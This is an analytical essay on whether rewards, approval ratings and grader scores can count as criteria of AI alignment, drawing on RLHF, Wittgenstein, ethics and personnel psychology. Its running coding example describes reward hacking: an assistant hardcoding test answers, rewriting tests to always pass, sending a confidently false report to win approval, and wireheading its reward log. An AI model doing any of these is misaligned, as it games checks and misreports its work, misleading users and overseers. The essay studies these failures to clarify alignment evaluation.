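# Can reward or human approval serve as a criterion of AI alignment?

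## How rewards, ratings and scores are used on AI systems

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems behave as they ought to, and a system that does is called aligned. In much of this work, developers train language models (programs that produce text, including computer code) on numerical rewards, collect ratings of the models' answers from users and paid workers, and score the models on tests before and after release. People often take a high reward, rating or score as a sign that the system is aligned.

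For example, a user might ask a coding assistant, a language model that can open and edit her files, to fix an invoicing program that gives wrong totals whenever a customer has a discount. The result can be judged in three ways. The project has unit tests, which are short programs that run code on known inputs and compare the output with the right answers. During training, passing these tests earns a *reward*, a number that the training algorithm uses to make some behaviour more likely and other behaviour less likely. The user can click a thumbs-up, which is an *approval rating*, a person's judgement that an output is good or better than another output. A second language model can read the edited files and the assistant's closing report and give them a mark, called an *evaluator score*. The user herself needed a program that adds up discounted invoices as she wanted and a true report of what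 the assistant had changed.

### What counts as aligned

Researchers disagree about what a system ought to do. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes two questions. The technical question is how to build values or principles into a system so that it reliably acts on them, and the normative question is which values or principles those should be. The candidates for what a system should follow are instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values.

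Instructions make a poor goal if the system follows them to the letter. King Midas got exactly what he asked for when everything he touched turned to gold. An assistant told to "make the failing test pass" can satisfy those words by deleting the test. Gabriel reports fairly clear agreement among technical researchers that nobody wants such literalism, and many of them instead aim to align systems with intentions, so that a system does what the user or the developer means it to do.

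That sense is still too narrow for some purposes, because instructions, intentions and preferences can all be misinformed, irrational or unethical, as *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) points out. Our user might want the totals wrong in her own favour, and an assistant that carried out her intention would overcharge her customers. So a second main sense of alignment requires a system to act by values or norms that people can justify to one another. Gabriel looks for principles that people would endorse on reflection even though their moral beliefs differ.

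Developers rely heavily on people's preferences because choices and clicks are easy to record, but a person may click on a link without gaining anything from it, as *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) observes. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) concludes that preferences carry information about our values and can serve as proxies for them (signals used in place of something that can't be measured directly), but that we should not align AI systems to preferences themselves.

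On all these views, the *standard* is whatever behaviour must in fact meet to count as aligned, whoever or whatever sets it. A *signal* is any number or verdict that someone attaches to behaviour, so rewards, approval ratings and evaluator scores are all signals. The standard for the coding assistant is that it fixes the bug as the user wanted and that its report is true.

### Policy, reward and reinforcement learning

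A *policy* is a system's way of choosing what to do. Formally, it is a function that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) starts with the example of a thermostat. The situation is the room's temperature, the actions are turning the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first the policy is close to random and the temperature swings wildly. After much trial and error, the policy turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm, because those choices have brought more reward.

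This loop of acting, receiving a number and adjusting is *reinforcement learning*. What the adjustments aim to raise is the expected sum of rewards:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\,r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_T\,\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r_1$ is the reward for its first action, $r_2$ is the reward for its second, and so on to the last of $T$ steps. A reward function $r$ determines each reward from the situation and the action taken in it. $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over all the runs the policy might produce, each weighted by its probability. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 on the third step adds 0.81.

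For a language model that answers a single question, the sum usually has only one term, because developers treat the whole answer as one action, give it one reward and drop the discount. A coding assistant takes many actions, such as opening files, editing them and running the program, but the reward often still comes only at the end. If a passing fix gets a reward of 1, a failing one gets 0, and the current policy passes in six attempts out of ten, then $J$ is 0.6. The training algorithm compares each attempt with the average and adjusts the model's internal parameters to make the actions in better attempts more probable and those in worse attempts less probable.

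### Learning from human feedback

No one can write down a function $r$ that measures how good an explanation or an apology is. Reinforcement learning from human feedback instead fits the function to people's judgements. Lambert describes the usual form of this method in three steps.

A raw language model only continues text, so developers first train it to answer requests, using examples of questions with good answers. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training procedure others followed, used roughly ten thousand such examples.

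Next, the model produces several answers to the same request and a person says which is better. Products also collect thumbs up or down, and some raters give marks from one to five, but according to Lambert's *Lecture 8*, almost everyone trains on comparisons. Even when raters record how much better an answer is, developers usually keep only which one was better. For InstructGPT, raters ranked four to nine answers to each request, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons.

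From these pairs developers build a *reward model*, a model that predicts human ratings and whose predictions then serve as the reward. It is usually a language model with its last stage altered to put out a single number. The Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952, links that number to the raters' choices. If $r(x, y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to request $x$, the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

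$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Suppose the reward model gives one fix for the invoicing bug a score of 2.0 and another a score of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and the formula predicts that people will prefer the first fix about 82% of the time. Training compares that prediction with a rater's actual choice. The penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the predicted probability of that choice. It is 0.20 if the rater picked the first fix and 1.70 if she picked the second. The algorithm then adjusts the reward model to lower the average penalty across all the pairs.

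The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so 12.0 and 10.5 would give exactly the same prediction as 2.0 and 0.5. A score of 2.0 alone therefore doesn't show whether a fix is good. Two fixes that both leave the bug in place can still get 2.0 and 0.5 if raters tend to like the tidier one.

In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) trace the Bradley-Terry formula to the matching of players in games. They find it unclear why the formula can turn comparisons of text into rewards, especially as people compare only a few of the possible pairs. Lambert calls it a useful approximation that often works well, which describes experience with the formula but doesn't explain why it works.

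In the third step, the language model trains against the reward model. It answers a fresh set of requests (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores the answers, and the reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Developers normally subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the trained model's probabilities move away from those of the starting model. They do this because the reward model is only a proxy, and training hard against it can raise the score while the answers get worse. For a similar reason, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, chose the name "reward model" because it describes something to optimise against, which they do not take to be an accurate picture of human values.

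### Automatic checks and grading models

When a program can check the answer, developers can do without a reward model. For mathematics, the program extracts the final answer and compares it with the known one. For code, it runs unit tests. In Lambert's example, a function that should return the *n*th Fibonacci number is tested on whether it returns 0 for 0, 1 for 1 and 55 for 10. The reward is 1 if all three tests pass and 0 if any fails. Some set-ups give partial reward based on the share of tests passed.

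Such checks look far more solid than a model of people's tastes, and Lambert says that most such set-ups skip the reward model because over-optimisation is not much of a problem in these domains. Yet his chapter on over-optimisation also describes outputs that satisfy the checking function without meeting the goal of training. These remarks can both be true, because some checks are easier than others to pass without doing the task. If the answer to a sum is 77, there are few ways to print 77 without having solved it, though a check on the final number misses any mistakes in the working. Three tests of a Fibonacci function are much easier to get around, since a table listing only those three answers would pass.

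Many requests have no checkable answer, but a language model can still grade the responses. In the simplest setup, the model receives a request, two responses and written instructions for judging them, then picks the better response or declares a tie. One widely used set of instructions includes a warning not to favour a response for its length or for coming first. Lambert notes that these graders have tended to do worse than purpose-built reward models on tests of how well they predict preferences.

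A more structured method gives the grader a *rubric*, a list of points to check for one request, often with weights. Developers frequently have another language model write it. A rubric for the invoicing bug might award 5 points if discounted totals are correct, 4 if the closing report is accurate, 3 if the rest of the program works as before and 1 if the explanation is short. A fix that meets every point except the accurate report would score 9 out of 13, or 0.69. This rubric is close to the standard, and closer than the unit tests are, but the grader still has to apply it. A grading model that reads the report without running the program has little evidence for judging the most important points.

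### Training, selecting and judging

Developers can use the same reward, rating or score for different purposes. When they use it to train a model, it affects how the model's parameters change.

Developers can also use the score to *select*. In best-of-N sampling, the model produces several answers to one request, a reward model scores them at, say, 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and the user sees only the answer that scored 0.7. This does not change the model. Developers can also select among models, for example by training five versions of a coding assistant and releasing the one with the highest score. Selection can also be part of training. In rejection sampling, developers have the model write perhaps ten to thirty answers per request and train on the ones with the best scores.

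Developers can also use a score to *judge* a finished system, as when a company publishes the share of bugs that its assistant fixed on a set of test projects. This doesn't change the assistant, but the company may well choose its next model by the same measure, and it is then using the score to select as well as to judge.

How much a score is worth as evidence depends on how it is used. An evaluator scoring a random sample of fixes will rate some too high and others too low. If the same evaluator picks the best of thirty, the fixes it rated too high are more likely to be chosen. A measure tends to become less reliable when it is used for selection in this way, which is known as Goodhart's law.

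### Reward hacking

Suppose the invoicing program has three unit tests for discounts, and the assistant writes code that recognises the three test invoices and returns the expected totals. Every test passes and the reward is 1, but real customers with discounts still get wrong bills. The assistant could also get the reward by editing the tests instead of the program. *Reward Function Design*, an essay on how to choose rewards for future systems, describes nearly the same case, in which a system rewarded for passing unit tests replaces them with a line that always returns "true".

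Both are *reward hacking*, which means getting a high reward without meeting the standard the reward was meant to represent. An assistant that tries to fix the bug but fails the tests is not reward hacking, because it did not get a high reward. An assistant that passes the tests by an unusual method is not reward hacking either, if the program works as the user wanted. The definition does not mention intent, so it applies whether or not the system in any sense meant to cheat. Usage varies, and *Reward Function Design* notes that the term's meaning has drifted recently.

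The other two signals may not reveal the trick either. If the assistant reports that it has corrected the discount calculation and that all tests pass, the user may well click the thumbs-up, and a grading model that sees only the report may give full marks. A grader that opened the test file could notice the edit. The assistant can therefore get three high marks without fixing the bug, although in an ordinary case those marks would be decent evidence that it had.

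Can a reward, an approval rating or an evaluator's score serve as a criterion of alignment, meaning a basis for judging that a system meets its standard, without being alignment itself? If so, is it still a criterion after a system has learned from it, or after developers have trained and selected systems to score well on it?

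## What it means for one thing to be a criterion of another

"Criterion" has different technical meanings in different fields. In the philosophy of language, a criterion is a ground for applying a word. In moral philosophy, it is whatever makes an act right, and in work psychology, it is the outcome that a test is supposed to predict. The claim that user approval is a criterion of alignment can be reasonable in one of these senses and plainly false in another.

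### Criteria and symptoms

The best-known philosophical use of "criterion" comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Blue Book*, notes he dictated to students in Cambridge in 1933–34. He imagines asking a doctor why she says a man has angina, meaning the throat disease rather than the heart condition. In his example, medical science defines angina as an inflammation caused by a particular bacillus. If the doctor answers that she found the bacillus in the man's blood, she gives the criterion, or "defining criterion", of angina. If she answers that his throat is inflamed, she gives a *symptom*, which experience has shown to go with the defining criterion. Saying that a man has angina if he has the bacillus is a loose way of stating the definition, while saying that he has angina whenever his throat is inflamed is a hypothesis that could turn out to be false.

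On this account, nobody can discover a symptom without already having a criterion. Wittgenstein supposes that we learn to say "he has toothache" of people who hold their cheek, and later notice a red patch on the cheek in the same cases. If someone asks how we know that the red patch means toothache, we can cite those observations. If they ask how we know that holding the cheek means toothache, we soon run out of answers, and Wittgenstein concludes that we have reached a convention.

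The same question applies to the claim that a high reward shows a system is aligned. If reward is a symptom of alignment, someone must have established by other means that systems were behaving as they should, and found that those systems also received high rewards.

Hertzberg's *Wittgenstein on Criteria and Practices* gives a plainer example from football. The criterion of a goal is that the ball passes the goal line while in play, because that is what "goal" means in the game. Someone outside the stadium can tell from a sudden roar that the home team has scored, but the roar is only evidence of a goal. A *constitutive criterion* is a condition that, like the ball crossing the line, makes something the case when it is met.

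Wittgenstein did not think there was always a line between criteria and symptoms. Doctors use the names of diseases without deciding which phenomena are criteria and which are symptoms, and he saw no great harm in that. People may also start to define a word by what used to be a symptom. Criteria can also change by law. Hertzberg notes that a person used to count as dead when her heart had stopped, but in some countries the legal criterion is now that her brain has stopped working.

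An AI company could likewise decide to call a model "aligned" if it scores above 90% on a certain test. Scoring above 90% would then be a constitutive criterion of "alignment" in the company's sense of the word. It would still be an open question whether the company's coding assistant fixes bugs as users want and tells them the truth about what it changed.

### Criteria that further facts can overturn

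Hertzberg thinks the angina passage has guided later debate in ways that Wittgenstein's use of the word "criterion" doesn't warrant. The word occurs in 41 remarks in the *Philosophical Investigations*, his main later work, and 39 of them concern things we say about people, for example that they are in pain, understand something or can read. None of these has an obvious counterpart to the bacillus in the angina passage.

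If a man clutches his leg and groans, his behaviour is a ground for saying that he is in pain. It would be odd to call this a statistical finding, since someone who saw no connection between groaning and pain would hardly have learned the word "pain". Yet the man may be acting. Many of Wittgenstein's readers concluded that such behaviour is a *defeasible criterion*, meaning that it is a ground for the judgement because of what the concept means, but further facts can overturn it. On their view, it differs from both the bacillus, which defines angina in Wittgenstein's example, and the inflamed throat, which is only a symptom.

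Wright (1984), in *Second Thoughts about Criteria*, lists five features that the orthodox reading gave to criteria of this kind:

- Someone who recognises that the criteria for a claim are met can thereby have knowledge that is proof against the sceptic.
- The criteria are necessarily good evidence for the claim, and so help to fix what it means.
- A claim typically has more than one criterion.
- Whether a criterion is met is a public matter.
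- Someone who knows that the criteria are met may always learn something more that takes her justification away.

The philosopher John McDowell objected in 1981 that grounds which further facts can overturn cannot give knowledge. To know that the man is in pain, I need a basis that guarantees it, and such a basis would still guarantee it whatever else I learned. But if I learned that he was rehearsing a play, his groaning would no longer support my belief. The groaning therefore never guaranteed that he was in pain, so observing it did not give me knowledge that he was.

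A defender of criteria can reply that a man's groaning entitles us to claim that we know he is in pain, and that we withdraw the claim if later evidence counts against it. Wright answers with a dilemma. If we could find out directly that the man is in pain, it is unclear why we should settle for a criterion. If we couldn't, we need some reason to think that the criterion is a sign of pain, and a convention doesn't give us one. We would call it a superstition, for example, if people agreed to treat early snowdrops as grounds for predicting a dry March.

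McDowell denied that we have the same ground in both cases. On his view, we can see that the man is in pain when he really is, but when he is acting it only looks to us as if we can. *Criteria for indefeasible knowledge*, a later discussion of this argument, suggests that its premises are inconsistent, because McDowell starts from the assumption that we can't tell the two experiences apart but needs to say that they differ in what they give us. Even if his solution is correct, it would help little in judging AI systems, because a user who reads a true report and a user who reads a convincing false one may both click the thumbs-up, and the developer sees only the click.

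Wright also doubts that a defeasible criterion can be *necessarily* good evidence, because if further facts can overturn it once, they can overturn it often. In his example, Jones sits miserably in a dentist's waiting room and complains of a bad molar. Normally we could reasonably believe that he has toothache. But if there had been a great deal of faked toothache, say because people wanted to get out of compulsory games, we might rightly hesitate to conclude this from his behaviour alone, even if we had no particular reason to suspect him. So whether such behaviour is good evidence depends on how people happen to act, and not only on the meaning of "toothache".

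Wright argues that a criterion can lose its force simply because we too often have to take back the claims we base on it, even if no one shows that the sufferers are frauds. This answers the objection that faking toothache could never become that common, since people can only fake it if there is genuine toothache behaviour to imitate.

He leaves room for a weaker notion of a criterion. We don't need experience to learn that such behaviour counts in favour of toothache, and we couldn't say what it would be like to confirm this by experiment. But we can learn from experience that the behaviour has become a poor guide. This weaker notion seems the right one for AI systems. Under it, approval may be part of the meaning of "what the user wanted", but it need not remain good evidence regardless of what assistants do to get it.

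### What makes an act right, and how to decide

In ethics, a *criterion of rightness* states what makes an act right, while a *decision procedure* is a method for choosing what to do. The distinction matters for act utilitarianism, the view that an act is right if it produces at least as much total wellbeing as anything else the person could have done. Critics object that the theory is useless in practice because nobody can work out all the consequences of an act. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, argues that objections based on practical difficulty fail because they do not sharply separate a criterion of rightness from a decision procedure. The criterion could be true even if nobody could use it to decide what to do.

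Amanda Askell's short essay *Act utilitarianism* uses a gun with a misaligned sight to illustrate the difference between what counts as success and what to aim for. Success is hitting the target, but the shooter does better by aiming two feet to the right. In meditation, success may be a mind clear of thoughts, but people who try to clear their minds may do worse at it than people who focus on their breathing.

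Askell gives several reasons why "maximise total wellbeing" would be a bad rule to live by even if it correctly states what makes acts right. It is too cumbersome for everyday decisions such as buying a can of soup. People also apply it naively. For example, a man might promise to watch your purse and then give it to a needy stranger, without considering that nobody will trust him again. And few of us would like to think our friends are calculating the moral value of a conversation while they talk to us. She thinks the rule may suit large, slow and impersonal decisions better, such as how to spend a government's money, where the stakes can justify the effort.

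A good procedure may not be a standard. Aiming two feet to the right works only while the shooter's sight is bent. If someone straightens it, a shooter who follows the rule perfectly will miss, and the shot will still be a miss even though he followed the rule.

A good procedure for fixing the invoicing bug is to write a test that reproduces the wrong total, change the code until that test passes, and then rerun the older tests. A fix made this way can still be wrong. "Fix the bug as the user wanted" states the standard correctly but is little help to a programmer looking at four hundred lines of code.

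Developers may have good reason to train on a reward that is not the standard, just as the shooter has good reason to aim at something other than the target. But if training on that reward produces a well-behaved assistant, this is evidence only that the reward is an effective means of training. We would still use the standard to judge whether the assistant is well behaved.

### Approved because good, or good because approved

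In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Euthyphro tells Socrates that the pious is what all the gods love. Socrates asks whether the gods love it because it is pious, or it is pious because they love it. Euthyphro says that they love it because it is pious. Socrates argues that, in that case, their love can't be what makes it pious, because its piety is their reason for loving it.

Socrates' argument works even if the gods love all pious things and nothing else. A perfect match between approval and goodness would therefore not show that approval makes things good. Likewise, agreeing with the standard on every answer anyone had checked would not make a reward model the standard.

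Whether human approval makes something right seems to depend on what is being approved. A user approves of the new invoice totals because she thinks they are correct. If she has misread them and they are wrong, her approval doesn't make them correct. But if she is choosing a colour for the heading of her invoices, blue may well be the right colour simply because she likes it. Similarly, a majority vote in a committee makes a motion pass, rather than detecting whether it has already passed.

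So the user's approval may settle some parts of the standard and be a fallible judgement about others. Some philosophers would give approval a larger role and say that a system ought to do what people would approve of if they were fully informed and had thought it over. That approval is hypothetical, so a real thumbs-up can only be evidence of it.

### The criterion problem in psychology

Since the early twentieth century, psychologists have tried to select job applicants who will do the job well. They call the outcome they trust the criterion, and they judge a selection test by how well it predicts that outcome. This differs from everyday English, in which a pass mark on an entrance test is a "criterion" for getting in. In the usual study, as Cronbach and Meehl (1955) describe it, the investigator gives people the test, obtains an independent criterion measure for the same people and computes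 the correlation between the two. In these terms, the coding assistant's unit tests, thumbs-up and grading score are all predictors, and the criterion is a working program with a true report.

A useful predictor can still be badly wrong about individual cases. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991), a report on how the American military measured job performance, gives an invented example of 400 people. Of the 100 with high test scores, 98 do the job adequately or better and two are unacceptable. Of the 100 with low scores, 53 do the job adequately or better, including two who are superior. The correlation between test scores and job performance is 0.40, which according to the report would not be unusual in practice.

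All of this assumes that the researchers have measured job performance correctly. In 1949 the psychologist Robert Thorndike defined the *ultimate criterion* as "the complete final goal" of a kind of selection or training. Researchers can't record that goal directly, so they use training grades, supervisors' ratings or work samples in its place. Such a measure is *deficient* if it misses an important part of the ultimate criterion, and *contaminated* if it reflects something that isn't part of it.

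Training grades can have both faults. They may leave out equipment handling, which can be crucial on the job, and they may depend more on verbal ability than the job does, because they come largely from written tests. The National Research Council considers contamination most serious when the irrelevant factor is also correlated with the predictor. For instance, a written aptitude test may predict training grades well partly because people with strong verbal ability do well on both.

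*Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), published by the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, gives the example of a supervisor who learns that a worker got a top score on a reasoning test and then rates the worker's decision-making. The score may influence the rating as much as the decisions do. A researcher who compares the score with the rating will find that they agree, and may wrongly conclude that the test predicts good decisions.

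Such faults are hard to correct because there is generally no ultimate criterion against which to check a criterion measure (Gottfredson, 1991, *The Evaluation of Alternative Measures of Job Performance*). Psychologists call this the *criterion problem*. Gottfredson quotes a 1957 remark that people in the field were working very carefully without knowing what they were doing.

The military project that both 1991 works discuss was developing at least sixteen types of performance measure. One of them, a hands-on score for Marine riflemen, combined twelve basic infantry tasks (60%), live firing (25%) and more advanced versions of two of the basic tasks (15%). An aptitude score that the Marines used to assign recruits correlated at 0.51 with performance in land navigation but only 0.13 with live firing. If the designers had given navigation more weight and shooting less, the aptitude score would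 probably have looked like a better predictor of who makes a good rifleman. Gottfredson sees the choice among measures as ultimately a matter of economic judgement and social values. The developers made the same kind of choice when they gave 5 points to correct totals and 4 to an accurate report in the rubric for the invoicing bug.

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a measurement captures what it is said to measure. The idea is most needed for things that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or technical proficiency. Researchers have to test construct validity indirectly. For example, a rating that captures technical proficiency should agree well with other measures of proficiency and should not depend much on how likeable the worker is.

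Gottfredson distinguishes construct validity from *relevance*, the relation between what a measure captures and the purpose the organisation wanted it for. The share of unit tests that an assistant passes may be an excellent measure of its skill at writing code that passes them, but that skill may have little to do with whether the assistant's reports are true.

### Three tests

We can use these distinctions to work out what kind of criterion a signal is, if any, by asking three questions about it.

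1. When the signal and the standard disagree, which is mistaken? If the signal can be mistaken, it is not a constitutive criterion.
2. Do we know the link between them from the concept or from experience? A link that we learn with the word itself suggests a criterion, and one that somebody had to discover suggests a symptom.
3. Does the link survive being aimed at? A signal may be good evidence as long as nobody tries to produce it and poor evidence once somebody does.

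Personnel psychology gives reasons to ask separately whether a measure remains a criterion once people aim at it. Supervisors and workers may not care how favourable a rating is if only researchers will see it. When pay and promotion depend on the rating, both have a stake in it and may try to game it. Gottfredson cites a 1983 finding that scores on the same performance measure are sometimes uncorrelated when one set is collected for research and the other for appraisal. A measure can also stop being a criterion without any gaming. A reader's comment under *Act utilitarianism* considers the advice to give to the most neglected charity. As people follow the advice, their donations make the charity less neglected, so the advice goes out of date.

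Checkmate is a criterion of winning at chess. It is a position in which one player attacks the other's king and no legal move can end the attack. If the board shows checkmate and the tournament's records show a draw, the records are wrong, because no further fact about who won could show the checkmate to be mistaken. We know from the rules that checkmate wins, so nobody had to study games to find out that the two tend to go together. A player who aims only at checkmate still wins every time she achieves it.

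Having more pieces than the opponent is merely a symptom of winning. It is fairly reliable in ordinary games, but a player who cares only about capturing pieces may take a bishop and be checkmated on the next move.

Checkmate constitutes winning a chess game, but it does not show that the winner played well. A chess program could also produce a record of a win without giving checkmate, by altering the stored result.

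None of the three signals in the coding example is like checkmate. The unit tests can pass while customers with discounts still get wrong bills, and they can fail on a correct program if whoever wrote them got the expected total wrong. The link between the tests and the standard is partly conceptual. If a customer with a 10% discount on a $100 order ought to pay $90, we don't need statistics to know that a program that charges her $95 is not fixed. A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, because the tests cover only some invoices. We infer that the other invoices are right too because, in our experience, programmers who get three different cases right have usually written a general rule. This inference fails if the assistant copies the three expected totals into the program. The tests are also deficient, in the psychologists' sense, because they do not check the assistant's report.

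The thumbs-up has a better claim to be a defeasible criterion, at least for part of the standard. The meaning of "want" connects what a person wants with what she accepts when she gets it, and her verdict may settle whether the heading is the right colour. But she can be mistaken about the totals and about whether the report is true, as she would admit once a customer complained. Her rating can also be contaminated, because a confident and friendly report may win her approval for a fix she hasn't tried. If assistants came to write such reports whether or not the fix worked, she would be in much the same position as someone looking at Jones after the wave of faked toothaches. Her approval would still count in the fix's favour, but it would no longer be a good reason to believe that the bug was gone.

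The grading model's score looks like a symptom. Its rubric may list exactly what the user wanted, but developers can only tell whether the model applies the rubric correctly by comparing its marks with careful checks of the same fixes, and where the two disagree, the mark is normally wrong. If the grader has read in the closing report that all tests pass, its high mark looks like independent confirmation of the unit tests but adds little to them, just as a supervisor's rating adds little if the supervisor has already seen the worker's test score. How reliable the score would remain if an assistant aimed for it depends on what the grader examines. If the mark rests on the report, the assistant can raise it by writing a more persuasive report. If the grader ran the program on invoices the assistant had never seen, a high mark would be much harder to get without fixing the bug.

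## Whether reward defines the goal or is evidence about it

None of the signals in the coding example settles whether the bug is gone, but in reinforcement learning theory, reward does seem to settle whether a policy succeeded. The theory defines the best policy as the one with the highest expected sum of rewards, $J(\pi)$, so within it, it makes no sense to say that a policy earned as much reward as possible and still failed. In an online comment, the user paul_dfr called this the "constitutive" interpretation of reward. On the "evidential" interpretation, reward is evidence of something else that the system is trying to achieve.

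Both interpretations concern the system's own goal. A defender of the constitutive view must also claim that the system ought to maximise the reward in order to draw conclusions about alignment.

### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, put forward the *reward hypothesis* in 2004. It holds that every goal or purpose can be treated as maximising the expected sum of a single number, the reward, that the agent receives over time. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists it among three dogmas that have shaped the field. As worded, the hypothesis is weaker than the constitutive view that reward defines the goal, because we may be able to treat a goal as a sum of rewards even if the rewards don't make it the goal.

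Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) argue in *Reward is enough* that maximising reward in a rich environment is enough to produce intelligence. For example, a squirrel that keeps its hunger down has to recognise good nuts, remember where it hid them and mislead other squirrels about the hiding place. They suggest that the choice of reward may not matter much. An agent that gets +1 for every round pebble it collects might have to learn about tides, persuade people to help, quarry new pebbles and build a corporation.

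This argument is about ability. A system that founded a company to quarry round pebbles would be very intelligent, but hardly anyone would want it. So reward could be enough for intelligence without being enough for alignment. (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, dispute even the claim about intelligence.) Silver and colleagues also describe reward as a measurement of progress towards a goal. Their kitchen robot maximises a signal that measures cleanliness, perhaps as judged by a person who checks occasionally. But a measurement can be wrong. For example, a robot could pass these checks by hiding the dirty pans.

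Games are the best case for the constitutive view. AlphaZero, a program that learned Go, chess and shogi, received a reward of 0 until the last move and then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. These rewards were not just a proxy for winning, because the program calculated them from the same rules that define a win. But the win is still defined by those rules rather than by the reward, so a +1 given by mistake to a player who had been checkmated would be a wrong reward.

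Many games also keep a score that isn't the point of playing. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a system trained on a boat-racing game that learned to score highly by circling in a small lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, while losing every race.

Tasks outside games usually have no score. A program that learns to play Ms. Pac-Man receives its points through a dedicated input, but an animal gets no points for eating an apple. It tastes the apple and has to work out what that taste is worth. Juechems and Summerfield (2019), in *Where does value come from?*, call this the "reward paradox". Fixing a bug in an invoicing program doesn't produce a score either, so a developer has to invent one and may do it badly.

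### Which goals a reward can express

Suppose Alice wants Bob, a learning agent, to do some task, and writes a reward function to get him to do it. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) use this example to distinguish what the task is from how Alice can express it to Bob. They treat reward as a way to express the task, and ask whether a *Markov* reward, which depends only on the current situation and action, can express every task Alice might have in mind.

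It can't. Their simplest example is a grid on which the agent must always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. The reason is easier to see in a small case. Suppose the coding assistant has to edit two files and may round half-cents up or down, provided that it does the same in both. The first file earns it $u_1$ for rounding up and $d_1$ for rounding down, and the second earns it $u_2$ or $d_2$. If both consistent choices are to be best, they must earn the same maximum, $M$:

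$$u_1 + u_2 = d_1 + d_2 = M$$

The two inconsistent choices earn $u_1 + d_2$ and $d_1 + u_2$. Their sum is also $2M$, and neither can exceed $M$, so each must equal $M$. Rounding up in one file and down in the other therefore earns as much as rounding the same way in both, and no choice of the four numbers can prevent this.

The problem disappears if the reward for the second file can depend on what the assistant did in the first, or if developers give one reward at the end for the finished project, as they often do with coding assistants. Still, Abel and colleagues found tasks with no matching reward in nearly every setting they tried, using 200 random sets of acceptable policies per setting in small artificial environments. They also give efficient methods for finding a suitable reward or determining that none exists. But even if some reward expresses a task in each of several environments,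 there may be no single reward that expresses it in all of them, so Alice needs to know where Bob will be working.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out exactly what has to be true of a goal for the hypothesis to hold. They represent a goal as a set of preferences over histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and over gambles between histories. The preferences must satisfy five axioms:

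- *Completeness*: of any two gambles, one is at least as good as the other.
- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Independence*: anyone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to the same toss for a banana or chocolate.
- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
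- *Temporal γ-indifference*: adding the same step at the start of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor $\gamma$, from 0 to 1, that depends only on that step.

They prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there is a reward $r$ and a discount $\gamma$ such that the value $u$ of a history beginning with step $t$ and continuing with $h$ is

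$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

Some goals that sound sensible violate the axioms. Suppose a company wants the most useful fix whose chance of losing customer data is at most 1%. Fix A is safe. Fix B is twice as useful but has a 2% chance of losing data, so the company prefers A. Now suppose a coin flip decides whether the company applies its chosen fix or does nothing. The gamble with B has only a 1% chance of losing data, which the company allows, and it is more useful than the gamble with A, so the company now prefers B's gamble. This reversal violates the independence axiom. One could argue that the company should assign a penalty to losing data instead of setting a limit, but that is an argument about what it should want, not evidence that it wanted a sum of rewards all along.

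Even for goals that satisfy all the axioms, the theorem starts with someone's preferences over histories and guarantees a reward that ranks those histories the same way. Bowling and colleagues extend the result to preferences held by a designer, who may observe more than the agent does. For example, a developer who hears from overcharged customers knows something that isn't in the assistant's record of its own work. If she writes a reward that ranks the histories differently from her preferences, she should change the reward. The reward hypothesis could therefore be true without making reward a constitutive criterion of anything.

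### Mistaken rewards and wireheading

Developers often correct mistaken rewards. If a mistyped unit test checks for $95 when the customer owes $90, they will say the test was wrong and fix it. If success were simply high reward, no reward could be mistaken.

A defender of the constitutive view could reply that the developers didn't correct anything and only replaced one goal with another. But the developers made the change because the customer owed $90, which was already true while the test still required $95. The defender could instead say that the reward defined only the system's goal, and that the developers then found they didn't like that goal. This is consistent, but the defender then has to give up the claim that a high reward shows alignment.

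The other standard objection is *wireheading*, in which a system takes over the channel that delivers its reward and gives itself the maximum. A coding assistant with access to the training machine might write a 1 into the log after every task, regardless of what it had done to the invoices. On the constitutive view, this would be perfect success, because no policy could receive more reward.

One could reply by defining reward by what happens in the world instead of by the number the training algorithm receives. If the reward is 1 for a working program and 0 for a broken one, then forging the log produces only a false record of reward. I think this is right, but it concedes most of the argument, because the number in the log is now a report that can be false, and the training algorithm has only that number to work with.

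In *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, Butlin (2021) asks whether AI systems that are meant to learn what humans value and act on it could take the human reward function as their target. By this he means a person's innate disposition to treat some things as good or bad when learning what else to value. Food, sex and some kinds of company are rewards in this sense, and injury and illness are negative rewards. Ice cream, books and particular friends are not rewards, because we have to learn to value them.

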